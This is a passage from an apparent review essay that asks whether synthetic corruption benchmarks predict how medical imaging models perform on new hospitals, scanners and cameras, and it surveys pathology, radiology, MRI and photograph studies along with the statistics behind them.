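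It is also unclear which of the nine corruptions account for the correlation. AlexNet's error on PatchCamelyon was 21% under JPEG compression and 38.5% under changes of hue. Images from new hospitals may well differ in hue, since laboratories stain tissue differently. Calculating the correlation separately for each corruption might have shown whether the colour changes account for most of it. If they do, a score based on colour alone could take less computation and predict failures better.

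The paper has one more hint that CE measures something clean error misses. After about 4,000 training steps, clean validation error levelled off but CE rose by one or two points, so Zhang and colleagues recommend stopping early. This result doesn't show whether stopping early also lowers error at new hospitals, but anyone with their data could easily check.

### The experts' realism check

Zhang and colleagues applied all 45 alterations to three lymph node images and three cervical images, producing 135 altered images of each type. Experts judged 127 of the altered lymph node images plausible and thought 130 of the altered cervical images likely to occur in practice. They could still recognise the correct diagnosis in 118 of the lymph node images and 127 of the cervical ones.

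The diagnoses matter because a corruption benchmark depends on the original label still being correct. This seems safe for the cervical cells. For the lymph nodes, the experts failed on 17 of 135 images (13%), so part of the model error measured by CE on that dataset may reflect information that the software destroyed. The percentages are rough because they are based on three original images per dataset, and one unusually hard original would affect 45 images.

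An image can look plausible without resembling the differences between hospitals. An air bubble under a coverslip, for example, is just as realistic at the hospital where the model was trained. The experts also did not estimate how often each fault occurs. Despite its statistical weaknesses, the correlation with test error is much better evidence on both points because it does not depend on anyone's judgment of plausibility.

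### Chest X-rays and eye images

No study seems to report a comparable correlation for radiography, MRI, CT, retinal images or skin images, even among papers from 2025 and 2026. Some studies measure either synthetic-corruption scores or cross-site failures, and others measure both without relating them.

In *On the Correlations between Performance of Deep Networks and Its Robustness*, Chong, Fang and colleagues (2023) tested the largest panel of networks in chest radiography. They trained 28 networks on CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, and tested them under six kinds of alteration at ten severities. Networks that were more accurate on everyday photographs tended to be more robust on altered X-rays, but accuracy on clean X-rays did not reliably predict robustness. Under strong alterations, the networks that were less accurate on clean X-rays tended to be more robust. The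 ranking of the models therefore depends on the severity, and an average over severities may combine contradictory rankings. The study correlated performance on clean and altered images only, so it cannot show which severity, if any, predicts the ranking at another hospital.

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports how networks trained on one public X-ray collection perform on collections from other institutions, but it gives no corruption scores to compare with those results. ResNet50 was the best network on ChestX-ray14, but on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a different hospital, it called nearly everything negative and its sensitivity was 0.001. AUC fell much less than measures that depend on a decision threshold, as one would expect if the models' outputs had shifted more than their ranking of patients.

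The paper attributes these failures mainly to the characteristics of the datasets and less to network design. If that is right, corruption scores are less useful for avoiding such failures, because developers mostly use the scores to choose between designs, and even a correct ranking doesn't help when every network fails.

Some papers treat corruption results as if they settled whether a model generalises. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) asks in its subtitle whether these models, which link images with text, are "truly generalizable", and addresses the question using corruption error on chest X-rays and eye images. It finds that newer models are more accurate on average but not correspondingly more robust to corruption, another sign that accuracy and corruption robustness are different things. This finding is useful for altered images, but it remains unclear what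 it implies for images from an unfamiliar eye clinic.

### Real images of poor quality

*MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) makes the claim closest to that of Zhang and colleagues. It tested 40 general and medical AI models that answer questions about images, using 18 kinds of simulated damage across seven types of imaging. Three radiologists set the milder severity to keep diagnostic features intact and the stronger one to make diagnosis difficult but still feasible. The models' ranks on simulated damage were very similar to their ranks on 2,000 questions about real clinical images of poor quality, with only a few swaps between neighbours. Liu and colleagues call the simulated scores "reliable proxies for real-world clinical performance rankings".

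The finding concerns poorer real images, which need not come from held-out hospitals. Liu and colleagues also give only a chart of ranks, without a correlation coefficient. Averaged over six skills, accuracy on synthetically damaged images ranged from 23.2% for DeepSeek-VL2 to 64.5% for GPT-5, while the damage lowered accuracy by only 3.0 points on average. Because the models differed by so much more than this, ranking them on *clean* images would probably have matched their ranking on the poorer real images nearly as well. Testing whether scores on damaged images predict better would require comparing them with clean accuracy, as Zhang and colleagues did.

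They also map image features using a medical image model, and 2,000 simulated and 2,000 real images fall into the same clusters. But the clusters correspond to types of imaging, so finding a damaged X-ray among other X-rays is little evidence that the damage is realistic.

### Dissimilar groups in place of hospitals

*The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) tested twelve pathology foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many slides, and two older ResNets on four datasets with eleven kinds of alteration. For each kind, their software searched within a set limit for the most harmful version, so their score is closer to a worst case than to the averages in most benchmarks. Under pixel-level changes such as noise and compression, the models scored an AUC of only about 0.4 to 0.6, which is close to chance.

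Yajnik and colleagues recognise that such tests miss broader differences in scanners, staining and patients. To approximate these differences, they grouped each dataset's images by similarity and tested each model on groups unlike those used to train its final layer. The average loss of AUC ranged from 0.02 on one dataset to 0.23 on another. Virchow2 and UNI2 were among the models that did well both on dissimilar groups and on altered images, while the ResNets did badly on both. The very large H-Optimus models lost little on the dissimilar groups, but their size gave them no advantage on altered images.

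Yajnik and colleagues correlated each score with the number of parameters in the model but did not correlate the two scores with each other, although they had the data to do so for fourteen models. Even a strong correlation would have been indirect evidence, because they held out no hospital and used software to form the groups from image features. A group could just as well be a type of tissue as a hospital.

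### Training on altered images

Other studies test whether a training method improves both robustness to corruption and performance on images from outside the training domain. *Are nuclear masks all you need for improved out-of-domain generalisation?* (2024) uses outlines of cell nuclei to train cancer classifiers. The method outperformed its rivals on out-of-domain images, and in most experiments it was also more robust to eight types of corruption. *MorphGen* (2025), which also trains a network to focus on the shapes of cells and tissue, performed well under five of eight distortions at a severe setting. It also includes tests on out-of-domain images, including tissue from the bladder and other organs.

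A method scoring best on both synthetic corruptions and unseen hospitals is weak evidence that one score predicts the other. Papers that propose a method are a poor sample for estimating this correlation, because they compare the method with only a handful of baselines and are more likely to be published if it wins.

Altering the training images is a more direct approach. *AdvBlur* (2025) adds blur while training a network to grade diabetic eye disease, and reports better results than other approaches on unfamiliar camera types and external datasets, without a loss on the original dataset. In the liver MRI study by Pritha and colleagues, the main network did no better when trained with random blur, noise and brightness changes that imitate differences between scanners. They tested it on each of three scanners in turn, leaving that scanner out of training. Neither result validates a corruption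 score, since training with blur could help at a new site even if blurred test images ranked the models wrongly. But the two studies suggest that the value of synthetic changes differs between kinds of imaging, which is a reason not to extend the cervical-cell result to MRI or retinal photographs.

### Held-out scanners in MRI

MRI researchers have documented real failures between scanners and built corruption benchmarks, but mostly in separate papers. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026) is typical. It cites Mårtensson and colleagues, who found that performance fell sharply when scanners and protocols differed from those in the training data, and then tests its own brain tumour models on simulated corruptions.

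Pritha and colleagues come nearer to a direct test, but with a different score. They measured how easily a classifier could identify the scanner used for an examination from the features a model extracts. They compared this with the C index on held-out scanners, which is the chance that the model ranks the sicker of two patients higher. Across 13 sets of features, the rank correlation was -0.37 (p = 0.21). The negative sign is what one might expect if models whose features identify the scanner do worse on new scanners, but the correlation was not statistically significant.

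They conclude that the strength of the scanner signal does not predict performance on a new scanner, but they have too little data to establish this. The correlation has the expected sign. If the 13 points were independent, the 95% interval would run from roughly -0.77 to 0.23, which includes strong relationships as well as none. Several of the points are variants of the same features, so the real uncertainty is greater.

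In a simulation in the same study, the team damaged the extracted measurements for 10%, 25% or 50% of one scanner's examinations, in 24 settings. When that scanner's examinations also appeared in the training data, the damage barely affected the overall result. The same problem can affect corruption tests, since many developers now routinely add blur, noise and colour changes to their training images. Two models' corruption scores may then differ mainly because their developers chose different training alterations, so anyone assembling a future panel of models would need to record those choices for each one.

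## Whether robustness to one change carries over to another

The second premise is that a model that withstands one kind of change should also withstand others. If robustness were a single general property, a benchmark would not have to imitate any particular scanner, because any varied set of corruptions would show which models are robust. Testing this premise requires many models and several kinds of change, and medical studies rarely have enough of either. Most of the evidence below therefore comes from research on everyday photographs, for which hundreds of trained networks are free to download.

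### 204 networks and seven real changes

Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks in 213 conditions. Seventy-eight of the networks were standard, and most of the others had been trained specifically for robustness or on far more data. The conditions included 38 synthetic corruptions and seven natural shifts, which are test sets of unaltered images that differ in some way from the training photographs.

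ImageNetV2 is a new set of photographs collected by the same procedure as the original test set. ObjectNet shows objects in unusual poses and cluttered scenes. Two more sets consist of single video frames. Another two use the same videos, but a model gets credit for a frame only if it also classifies up to 20 similar neighbouring frames correctly. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) says this gives it "a strong selection bias".

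Taori and colleagues calculated each model's effective robustness under each condition, meaning its accuracy beyond what its clean accuracy predicts. They then correlated effective robustness under corruption with effective robustness to each natural shift, leaving out the standard models because these define the expected accuracy. The table gives some of the results.

| Corruption | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet video frames | YouTube frames | ImageNet video, neighbouring frames |
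|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Contrast | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.05 | -0.61 |

A slightly different calculation in the same paper gives 0.24, -0.01, 0.61 and 0.52 for the first four figures in the top row. The average corruption score is therefore nearly useless for ObjectNet and weak for ImageNetV2, but moderately informative for video frames. This may be because video frames, like many of the corrupted images, are often blurred and compressed.

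No single corruption is a good predictor for every kind of change. Noise is the best predictor in the table for neighbouring frames and the worst for ObjectNet. The correlation for contrast even changes sign between test sets, and models that coped unusually well with altered contrast tended to do unusually badly on neighbouring frames. A developer who didn't know which kind of change to expect could not tell from these results which corruption to trust.

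The correlation also depends on how the corrupted images are produced. Taori and colleagues tested 18 kinds of corruption in two versions, one from the published ImageNet-C files and one generated by their own software during the test. They kept the versions separate because saving an image as a JPEG can affect accuracy. For ObjectNet, the correlation with brightness corruption is 0.48 using the saved files and 0.11 using the images generated during the test.

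A large gain in accuracy on corrupted images can come with little gain in effective robustness on ImageNetV2. An ordinary ResNet-50 in the collection classified 76.1% of clean photographs and 41.6% of corrupted ones correctly. A version trained with two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, scored 75.8% and 58.3%. Its accuracy under corruption was almost 17 points higher, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.7 points higher (-0.08 against -0.77). A second ordinary ResNet-50 scored -0.36 on the same measure, so more than half of that difference could be variation between training runs.

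The same two methods did much better on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, achieving an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Robustness to one natural shift therefore does not guarantee robustness to another, and real-world robustness, like corruption robustness, is not a single property.

### Training on one corruption

Taori and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 on particular corruptions to test whether robustness to one carries over to another, for example whether learning to cope with blur also helps with noise. The benefit was mostly limited to the corruption used in training.

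The published results include 13 ResNet-50s, each trained on one kind of corruption. Only five had a higher average accuracy over all corruptions than an ordinary ResNet-50 from the same training setup, which scored 42.1%. The best, trained on Gaussian noise, reached 45.6%. Training on fog lowered the average to 37.9%. A network trained on a combination of noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG compression reached 51.8%, though this average includes the four kinds of change it had seen.

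Robustness did transfer to real images in one case. The network trained on JPEG-compressed images was 6.3 points more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 on YouTube frames, although its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was slightly negative (-0.21). Compression is common in online video, so the simulated change probably resembled the real one. Resemblance can't be the whole explanation, because training on greyscale images also raised accuracy on the YouTube frames by 1.8 points.

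A corruption can help identify robust models even when training on it doesn't help produce them. In the table above, brightness had the highest correlation with ImageNetV2, at 0.56, but a network trained on brightness changes had an effective robustness of -0.28 on ImageNetV2, hardly different from the ordinary network's -0.36.

### Real snow, fog and darkness

The best case for synthetic corruptions comes from driving scenes. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied networks that divide street scenes into regions such as road, car and pedestrian. The networks were trained on Cityscapes, which contains images from 50 cities in and around Germany in typical weather. The team applied 15 synthetic corruptions to Cityscapes images at severity 3 and compared the results with performance on ACDC, which contains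 similar scenes at night and in real fog, rain and snow. ACDC therefore tests the effect of poorer visibility, but does not specifically test the effect of a new camera.

The measure was mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each category, it divides the area where the predicted and correct regions overlap by the area that either covers, and then averages over categories. The correlations across models were:

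| Synthetic change | Real change | Pearson's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first figure that "we do not need to go into the wild to capture images". The lower rows support a narrower conclusion. Synthetic snow is a good substitute for real snow, although it does not look much like it. Synthetic fog is a poor substitute for real fog, and frost, which the software makes by laying a picture of ice over the scene, works better than fog. A corruption's name and appearance seem to be poor guides to which models will fail. For medical imaging, this makes it less useful to ask experts whether a simulated artefact looks plausible, as Zhang and colleagues did with their slides.

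The paper lists 26 network designs trained on Cityscapes. If they were independent, the 95% interval would be 0.72 to 0.94 for snow and -0.04 to 0.65 for fog, so the difference between snow and fog is probably real. But many of the designs are closely related, such as six sizes of the SegFormer network, so the true intervals are wider.

Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw performance without controlling for clean performance. If clean performance correlated at 0.87 with both the synthetic and the real results, it would account for the whole 0.759 correlation between them. Correlations that high are possible among models ranging from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023). The gap between snow and fog is harder to explain by clean performance, because the same models, with the same clean performance, produced both figures.

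*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a companion benchmark from the same group, compared network designs trained separately on Cityscapes and on ADE20K, a collection of more varied scenes. Designs that did well on clean images from one collection also did well on clean images from the other, but their worst results under corruption were only weakly correlated between the two. A design that resists corruption in chest X-rays may therefore lose that advantage when a developer retrains it for retinal photographs.

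### Families of corruption

Robustness may still carry over between changes that are alike. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, worked out which ones are alike from how networks respond to them. They took 40 corruptions and trained a separate network on each. For two corruptions a and b, they calculated an overlap score:

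overlap = ½ × [(R_b(A) − R_b(0)) / (R_b(B) − R_b(0)) + (R_a(B) − R_a(0)) / (R_a(A) − R_a(0))]

Let A be a network trained on corruption a, B a network trained on corruption b, and 0 a network trained only on clean images. R_b(A) is the share of its clean accuracy that A keeps under corruption b. The first fraction measures how much training on a helps against b, relative to training on b itself. Suppose a network trained only on clean images keeps 50% of its accuracy under blur, a network trained on blur keeps 80%, and one trained on noise keeps 65%. Noise training then provides half the benefit of blur training against blur. If blur training also provides half the benefit of noise training against noise, the overlap is 0.5. Negative overlap scores count as zero.

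Software then sorted the 40 corruptions into six families by their patterns of overlap. Five are easy to interpret as spatial distortions, blurs, changes in lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions, while the sixth is a mixture. To check the grouping, Laugros and colleagues measured how much accuracy 21 other networks lost under each corruption. The losses had an average correlation of 0.67 for two corruptions from the same family and 0.10 for two from different families.

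They then built thousands of small benchmarks by drawing corruptions at random from the families, and compared each with five natural shifts: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and a collection of sketches. Three features of a benchmark affected its average correlation with accuracy loss on these five test sets.

- **Number of families.** With six corruptions, the correlation was 0.668 when they came from two families, 0.694 from three and 0.716 from all six.
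- **Size.** With all six families represented equally, it rose from 0.716 for six corruptions to 0.740 for twelve and 0.748 for eighteen.
- **Balance.** When the team replaced corruptions in the twelve-item benchmarks so that some families dominated, it fell from 0.740 to as low as 0.680.

ImageNet-C, which has 15 corruptions, scored 0.702, slightly less than benchmarks with only one corruption from each family. But it did better on ImageNetV2, scoring 0.857 compared with 0.785 for the largest balanced benchmarks, and Laugros and colleagues could not explain this exception. All these gains are small for a panel of 21 networks. If the networks were independent, the 95% interval around a single correlation of 0.748 would run from 0.47 to 0.89.

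The case for covering several families of corruption is still fairly strong, because it agrees with what Taori and colleagues found when they trained on single corruptions. Medical benchmarks would need their own families, since tissue images and X-rays may respond differently from photographs. In the pathology benchmark from Zhang and colleagues, only two of the nine corruptions, hue and saturation, directly distort colour, so averaging all nine equally could easily hide a weakness to differences in staining.

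### Choosing a model with altered images

In *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization*, Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum (2024) examined whether testing candidate models on altered images helps developers choose a better one. They altered each validation image ten times, using one randomly chosen change from each of ten groups. The groups contained 76 changes, from blur and weather to artistic effects and geometric distortion. For each task, they selected one training method using the clean images and one using the altered images, and tested both on unfamiliar data.

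| Unfamiliar test data | Accuracy of the method chosen on clean images | Accuracy of the method chosen on altered images | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings, cartoons and sketches, after training on photographs | 51.8% | 65.9% | 66.2% |
| Other collections of digits | 72.5% | 82.6% | 83.8% |
| Photographs in other surroundings | 26.9% | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| Lymph node tissue from two held-out hospitals | 78.7% | 93.6% | 94.5% |

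The last row uses Camelyon17, with networks trained on images from three hospitals and tested on images from two others. Choosing a network by its accuracy on clean images gave a selection regret of 15.7 points, compared with 0.9 points when choosing by results on altered images. This is the second test of altered images against results at unseen hospitals, after the cervical-cell study, and its result is also favourable.

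This is still only one choice on one dataset, and the size of the gain depends on the baseline. Ordinary training, the method chosen by clean validation, scored 78.7% in this experiment but is listed at 86.4% on the same two hospitals in the paper's comparison with earlier methods. Against the higher baseline, the method chosen on altered images gains about 7 points instead of 15. Nearly all of that 7-point gain comes from one hospital, where accuracy rises from 82.3% to 94.9%. At the other, it rises from 90.6% to 92.2%.

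Unusually, some of the candidates also learned from outlines of the objects or tissue as well as from ordinary images, and testing on altered images favoured one of these. Once the developer had chosen such a method, altered images were hardly better than clean ones for tuning it. On Camelyon17, using altered images instead of clean ones improved accuracy by at most 0.5 points when setting the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, and by at most 0.1 points when setting the weight given to outlines. Altered images seem to help most when the candidates learn to use different features of the image.

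Efthymiadis and colleagues also found that their score overestimated a rival method, ACVC, probably because ACVC's training included some of the changes used for testing. They trained their own methods on half of the groups of changes and validated on the other half, then swapped the halves. This precaution works because training on one group doesn't fully prepare a network for another.

### Why the results differ

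These studies seem to disagree most on ImageNetV2. Laugros and colleagues report a correlation of 0.857 between accuracy lost on ImageNet-C and accuracy lost on ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues report about 0.25 for a similar set of corruptions and the same ImageNetV2 photographs.

| Study | Models compared | Real change | Correlation with average corruption score | Clean accuracy removed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
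| Laugros and colleagues | 21 | ImageNetV2 | 0.86 | No |
| Taori and colleagues | About 126 | ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Taori and colleagues | About 126 | ImageNet video frames | 0.60 | Yes |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | About 26 | Night, fog, rain and snow | 0.76 | No |

Clean accuracy probably explains much of the disagreement. Laugros and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy, which is a fair comparison only between models with similar clean accuracy. They write that their models meet this condition, but those models include both a small ResNet-18 and a very large network with extra pretraining. In Taori and colleagues' results, networks of the same kinds range from about 62% to 82% accuracy on clean photographs. If clean accuracy correlated at 0.9 with both drops, the partial correlation between the drops, controlling for clean accuracy, would be (0.857 − 0.81) / 0.19, or 0.25. The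 0.9 is only illustrative, but the calculation shows that the two studies could be describing the same relationship.

Clean accuracy may also partly explain why larger benchmarks predicted better. Averaging over more corruptions cancels out the effects specific to each and leaves what they share. If clean accuracy is part of what they share, a larger benchmark will correlate more strongly with it, and so agree better with any other test that also correlates with it. Laugros and colleagues could check this by adding clean accuracy to their analysis.

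The correlation also depends on which models are compared. Agnihotri and colleagues compared designs spanning eight years of progress, whereas a hospital would normally choose among recent ones. If the spread of corruption scores were half as large and the relation otherwise unchanged, their correlation of 0.76 would fall to about 0.50. The panel behind Taori and colleagues' controlled figures includes many networks trained specifically to resist artificial changes. Such training can raise a corruption score without affecting anything else, which weakens the correlation. A panel of medical models all trained without augmentation might give a higher correlation.

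The remaining factor is how closely the simulated change resembles the real one. This helps to explain why, within the same study and panel, corruption scores can predict results on video frames but not on ObjectNet, where the objects appear in unusual poses. Blurring or recolouring a picture does not change an object's surroundings, and in the study by Efthymiadis and colleagues, altered images added only 2.3 points on photographs in other surroundings, compared with 14 points on paintings, cartoons and sketches.

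Acquisition shift should be an easier case, because it changes the image but not the scene. To isolate this kind of change, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed 2,000 photographs on a screen in a dark room and photographed them again with a real camera. They switched the lights on and off and varied the camera's sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture, producing 202,000 images. Existing digital augmentations did not adequately cover the resulting changes. Adding real camera variations to the usual augmentations during training made networks more robust both to the camera changes and to ImageNet-C, so some robustness evidently carries over between real and simulated changes in acquisition. The team varied camera settings but did not test on a held-out device.

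The strength of a corruption can affect how models rank as much as its type does. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested networks at seven levels of ImageNet-C's contrast corruption and found that their ranking changed from level to level. The ranking of the chest X-ray networks tested by Chong and colleagues also changed as the alterations grew stronger. A corruption similar in type to a real change may therefore still produce the wrong ranking because it is too strong or too weak.

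### Equally accurate copies

Statistical control for clean accuracy always depends on a fitted curve. Another way to remove the influence of clean accuracy is to compare models that have the same clean accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 with different random seeds, and 30 copies of a larger network, BiT. The clean accuracy of the copies of each network is nearly the same. The BiT copies shared the same pretraining on 300 million images and differed only in the random choices made during fine-tuning, the shorter final stage of training. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets. All corruptions are at severity 5.

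| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If the results on pixelated images follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically differ by about 11 points. Sampling error is only about 0.2 points with 50,000 test images, so it cannot explain this difference. Pretraining on far more data did not remove this variation. It made BiT's results more consistent than ResNet-50's on pixelated images, but BiT's results were less consistent under altered contrast.

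If robustness were general, a copy that handled pixelation unusually well should also handle motion blur or a change of contrast unusually well. D'Amour and colleagues found only weak correlations between the copies' scores on different corruption tests, and every 95% interval included zero for both networks. These results show no sign of general robustness, but with 50 copies, an interval that includes zero can still extend to about 0.5, so moderate correlations remain possible.

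This finding is narrower than the one from Taori and colleagues because it concerns copies of one design, which differ only by chance. Different designs may vary in ways that affect several corruptions together. DeepAugment and AugMix, for example, raised average accuracy across the whole set of corruptions. The variation between copies still matters to hospitals, because each hospital installs one particular trained network. If the manufacturer retrains that network with a new seed, the old corruption score may no longer apply, even if clean accuracy stays within a tenth of a point.

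The copies also differed on real photographs, though by less. D'Amour and colleagues calculated how much the accuracies of the ResNet-50 copies would vary on ObjectNet if errors fell at random among them. The observed variation was larger than that (p = 0.002), so some copies were better than others on ObjectNet. On the standard test of clean photographs, the variation was not significantly larger than expected by chance (p = 0.203).

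### An unfamiliar retinal camera

In its medical part, the same study tested ten copies of an eye-disease model on images from a type of camera held out of training. The copies were trained on retinal photographs from the United States and India and differed only in their random starting values for fine-tuning.

The copies' AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. The difference remained significant after the team allowed for the new camera's smaller sample of 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). A two-sided test, which also allows for less variation on the new camera, would give p ≈ 0.014. The size of the effect is uncertain with only ten copies and one new camera, but as in the results on photographs, models that look equivalent on familiar images can differ on unfamiliar ones.

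A corruption score would be most useful here, because clean accuracy gives the developer almost no help in choosing a copy. However, D'Amour and colleagues did not correlate corruption scores with performance on the new camera. Their experiment shows that the copies performed differently on that camera, but not whether blur, noise or colour changes would have predicted the differences. The results on photographs give some reason for doubt, since a copy's success with one corruption was a poor predictor of its success with another. A corruption that closely matched the difference between the cameras might be a better predictor.

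The missing comparison would take fairly little work, since it needs only altered versions of the existing test images. Ten fine-tuned copies of the model would be too few, because a correlation would have to exceed 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. With 50 copies, the threshold falls to about 0.28. Fine-tuning 40 more would probably be easier than collecting images from another clinic, although 287 images from the new camera would still give only a rough estimate of which copy was best.

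## Why a new scanner differs from added noise or blur

The third premise is that simulated changes resemble real acquisition shifts. In the studies of photographs, robustness carried over mainly between similar changes, so a corruption score should be most useful when a new scanner alters images much as the software does. Scanners blur images and add noise, but they also change every image from a site in the same way, and a consistent change can affect a model very differently from random noise of the same size.

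### What makes a change structured

Suppose two hospitals could image the same patients. Let xᵢ be the image of patient i at the hospital that supplied the training data. The second hospital makes a structured change if, apart from some random variation, its image of the same patient is

x′ᵢ = T(xᵢ)

with the same transformation T for every patient. This is a simplification, since a better scanner can also record details that xᵢ lacks.

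T usually combines several steps. A slide passes through staining, optics, a sensor, colour processing and compression, while an MRI or CT image also depends on the calculation that reconstructs it from raw measurements. Each step works on the output of the one before. Sharpening and compression, for example, spread sensor noise over neighbouring pixels, so T changes pixels in a correlated way. T may also carry information about the diagnosis, as in the liver MRI study, where cirrhosis was more common on some scanners than on others.

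For a generic corruption, the software draws a new random change εᵢ for each image:

x′ᵢ = C(xᵢ, εᵢ)

Gaussian noise differs most clearly from a scanner change because it is independent between images and between pixels. Some other standard corruptions are more structured. A blur or brightness change of fixed strength applies one rule to the whole test set and changes neighbouring pixels together. But benchmarks usually apply such changes one at a time, at strengths that don't correspond to any device, and in the same way to healthy and diseased cases. Simulations fitted to measured devices are meant to estimate T itself.

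### Examples from slides, MRI and CT

Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* that slide scanners differ in optical sharpness, light source and compression software. A scanner with a slightly bluer light source, for instance, shifts the colour of every nucleus on every slide. A model that has learned to recognise cancer partly from dark purple nuclei would make the same kind of error in patient after patient.

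In MRI, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, point to settings such as echo time (TE), the delay between exciting the tissue and recording its signal. In a simple type of scan, the signal is proportional to e^(−TE/T2), where T2 measures how slowly a tissue's signal fades. Raising the echo time from 50 to 100 milliseconds reduces the signal by 63% in a tissue with a T2 of 50 milliseconds and by 39% in one with a T2 of 100 milliseconds. The longer echo time therefore changes the relative brightness of the tissues in every patient, whereas dimming the whole image would reduce both signals by the same percentage.

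CT scans can differ in slice thickness. A nodule 2 mm thick can fill a 1 mm slice but at most 40% of a 5 mm slice, which reduces its contrast with the surrounding lung to about 40% of what it was in the thinner slice. The thicker slice also averages over more tissue, which reduces random noise by a factor of about 2.2 (√5) at the same dose. The image therefore looks cleaner but small nodules are harder to see, a combination that added noise cannot imitate. Blurring the finished image comes closer, but it also softens the outlines of vessels that run straight through the slice, and a thicker slice leaves those outlines sharp.

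### Why a small, consistent shift can matter more than noise

A simple model shows how much the structure of a change can matter. Suppose a model multiplies each of an image's d pixels by a weight and adds the results, so its score is w·x. If software adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel, the score changes by a random amount with standard deviation

σ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Most of the noise cancels out, because about as many pixels push the score up as push it down.

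The noise itself, as a vector of d numbers, has a typical length of σ√d. Now replace it with a fixed shift of the same length that points in the same direction as w, so that it brightens pixels with positive weights and darkens those with negative ones. Nothing cancels, and the score changes by

σ√d‖w‖

This is √d times as much, or 224 times for a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels (d = 50,176). The change from a fixed shift also has the same sign in every image, so the average error over a large test set is as large as the error in one patient, whereas errors from noise average out across patients.

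This is the worst possible direction, and real shifts may not be close to it. If the angle between the shift and w is θ, the score changes by σ√d‖w‖cos θ. For a random direction, cos θ is typically around 1/224, so the shift moves the score about as much as noise does, but it moves every image's score the same way. At cos θ = 0.1, the effect is 22 times that of noise. A real scanner could plausibly reach such values, because it changes colour, contrast and sharpness, which models may also use to recognise disease.

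Two models can respond identically to noise but very differently to a shift in brightness. Suppose one model gives every pixel the same positive weight, so it measures overall brightness, and another gives that weight to pixels in the left half of the image and its negative to pixels in the right half. Both have the same ‖w‖, so noise changes their scores by the same amount. But brightening every pixel by σ changes the first model's score by 224 times as much as the noise does, and leaves the second model's score unchanged. Noise tests would not distinguish these models, even though the first could fail on a brighter scanner.

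Noise and a fixed shift also cause different kinds of error. Suppose half of the patients have the disease. Diseased patients' scores average 1 and healthy patients' scores average −1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the model flags anyone who scores above 0.

| Change | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 84% | 84% | 0.92 |
| Random noise that moves scores by 1 on average (standard deviation) | 76% | 76% | 76% | 0.84 |
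| Fixed shift that lowers every score by 1 | 50% | 98% | 74% | 0.92 |

Noise and the fixed shift lower accuracy by a similar amount. Noise also lowers AUC because it changes how the model ranks the patients. The shift leaves AUC unchanged, as in the earlier ten-patient example, but makes the model miss half of the diseased patients. A shift in the worst direction does this with pixel changes 224 times smaller than the noise. Moving the threshold would correct for the shift, but it would not restore the ranking changed by noise.

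Deep networks are not linear, so a new scanner may shift some patients' scores more than others, and AUC may fall as well. Still, the linear case suggests that a new scanner could harm decisions made at a fixed threshold more than the model's ranking of patients.

### Equally accurate models with different weaknesses

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect in a simple neural network that they could analyse mathematically. The network computes

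f(x) = θ · s(Wx)

The matrix W holds random weights that stay fixed, s is a simple nonlinear function, and training adjusts only θ. When the networks and training sets are very large, two networks with different random W have practically the same error on ordinary test data, but their predictions differ almost as much as that error allows.

The team then added the same small shift to every test input, chosen to harm one of the networks as much as possible. That network's squared error roughly tripled, while the other network, which was just as accurate on ordinary data, was almost unaffected. Simulations with 80-dimensional inputs, averaged over 50 runs, agreed with the theory.

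The two networks differed only in their random weights, so no one could have predicted from their design or clean accuracy which one the shift would harm. This may also be why copies of the eye-disease model performed differently on an unfamiliar camera. However, D'Amour and colleagues chose the shift to harm a particular network, and scanners are not designed that way. Their result proves that a small shift can make equally accurate models perform differently, but not that real scanners often do so.

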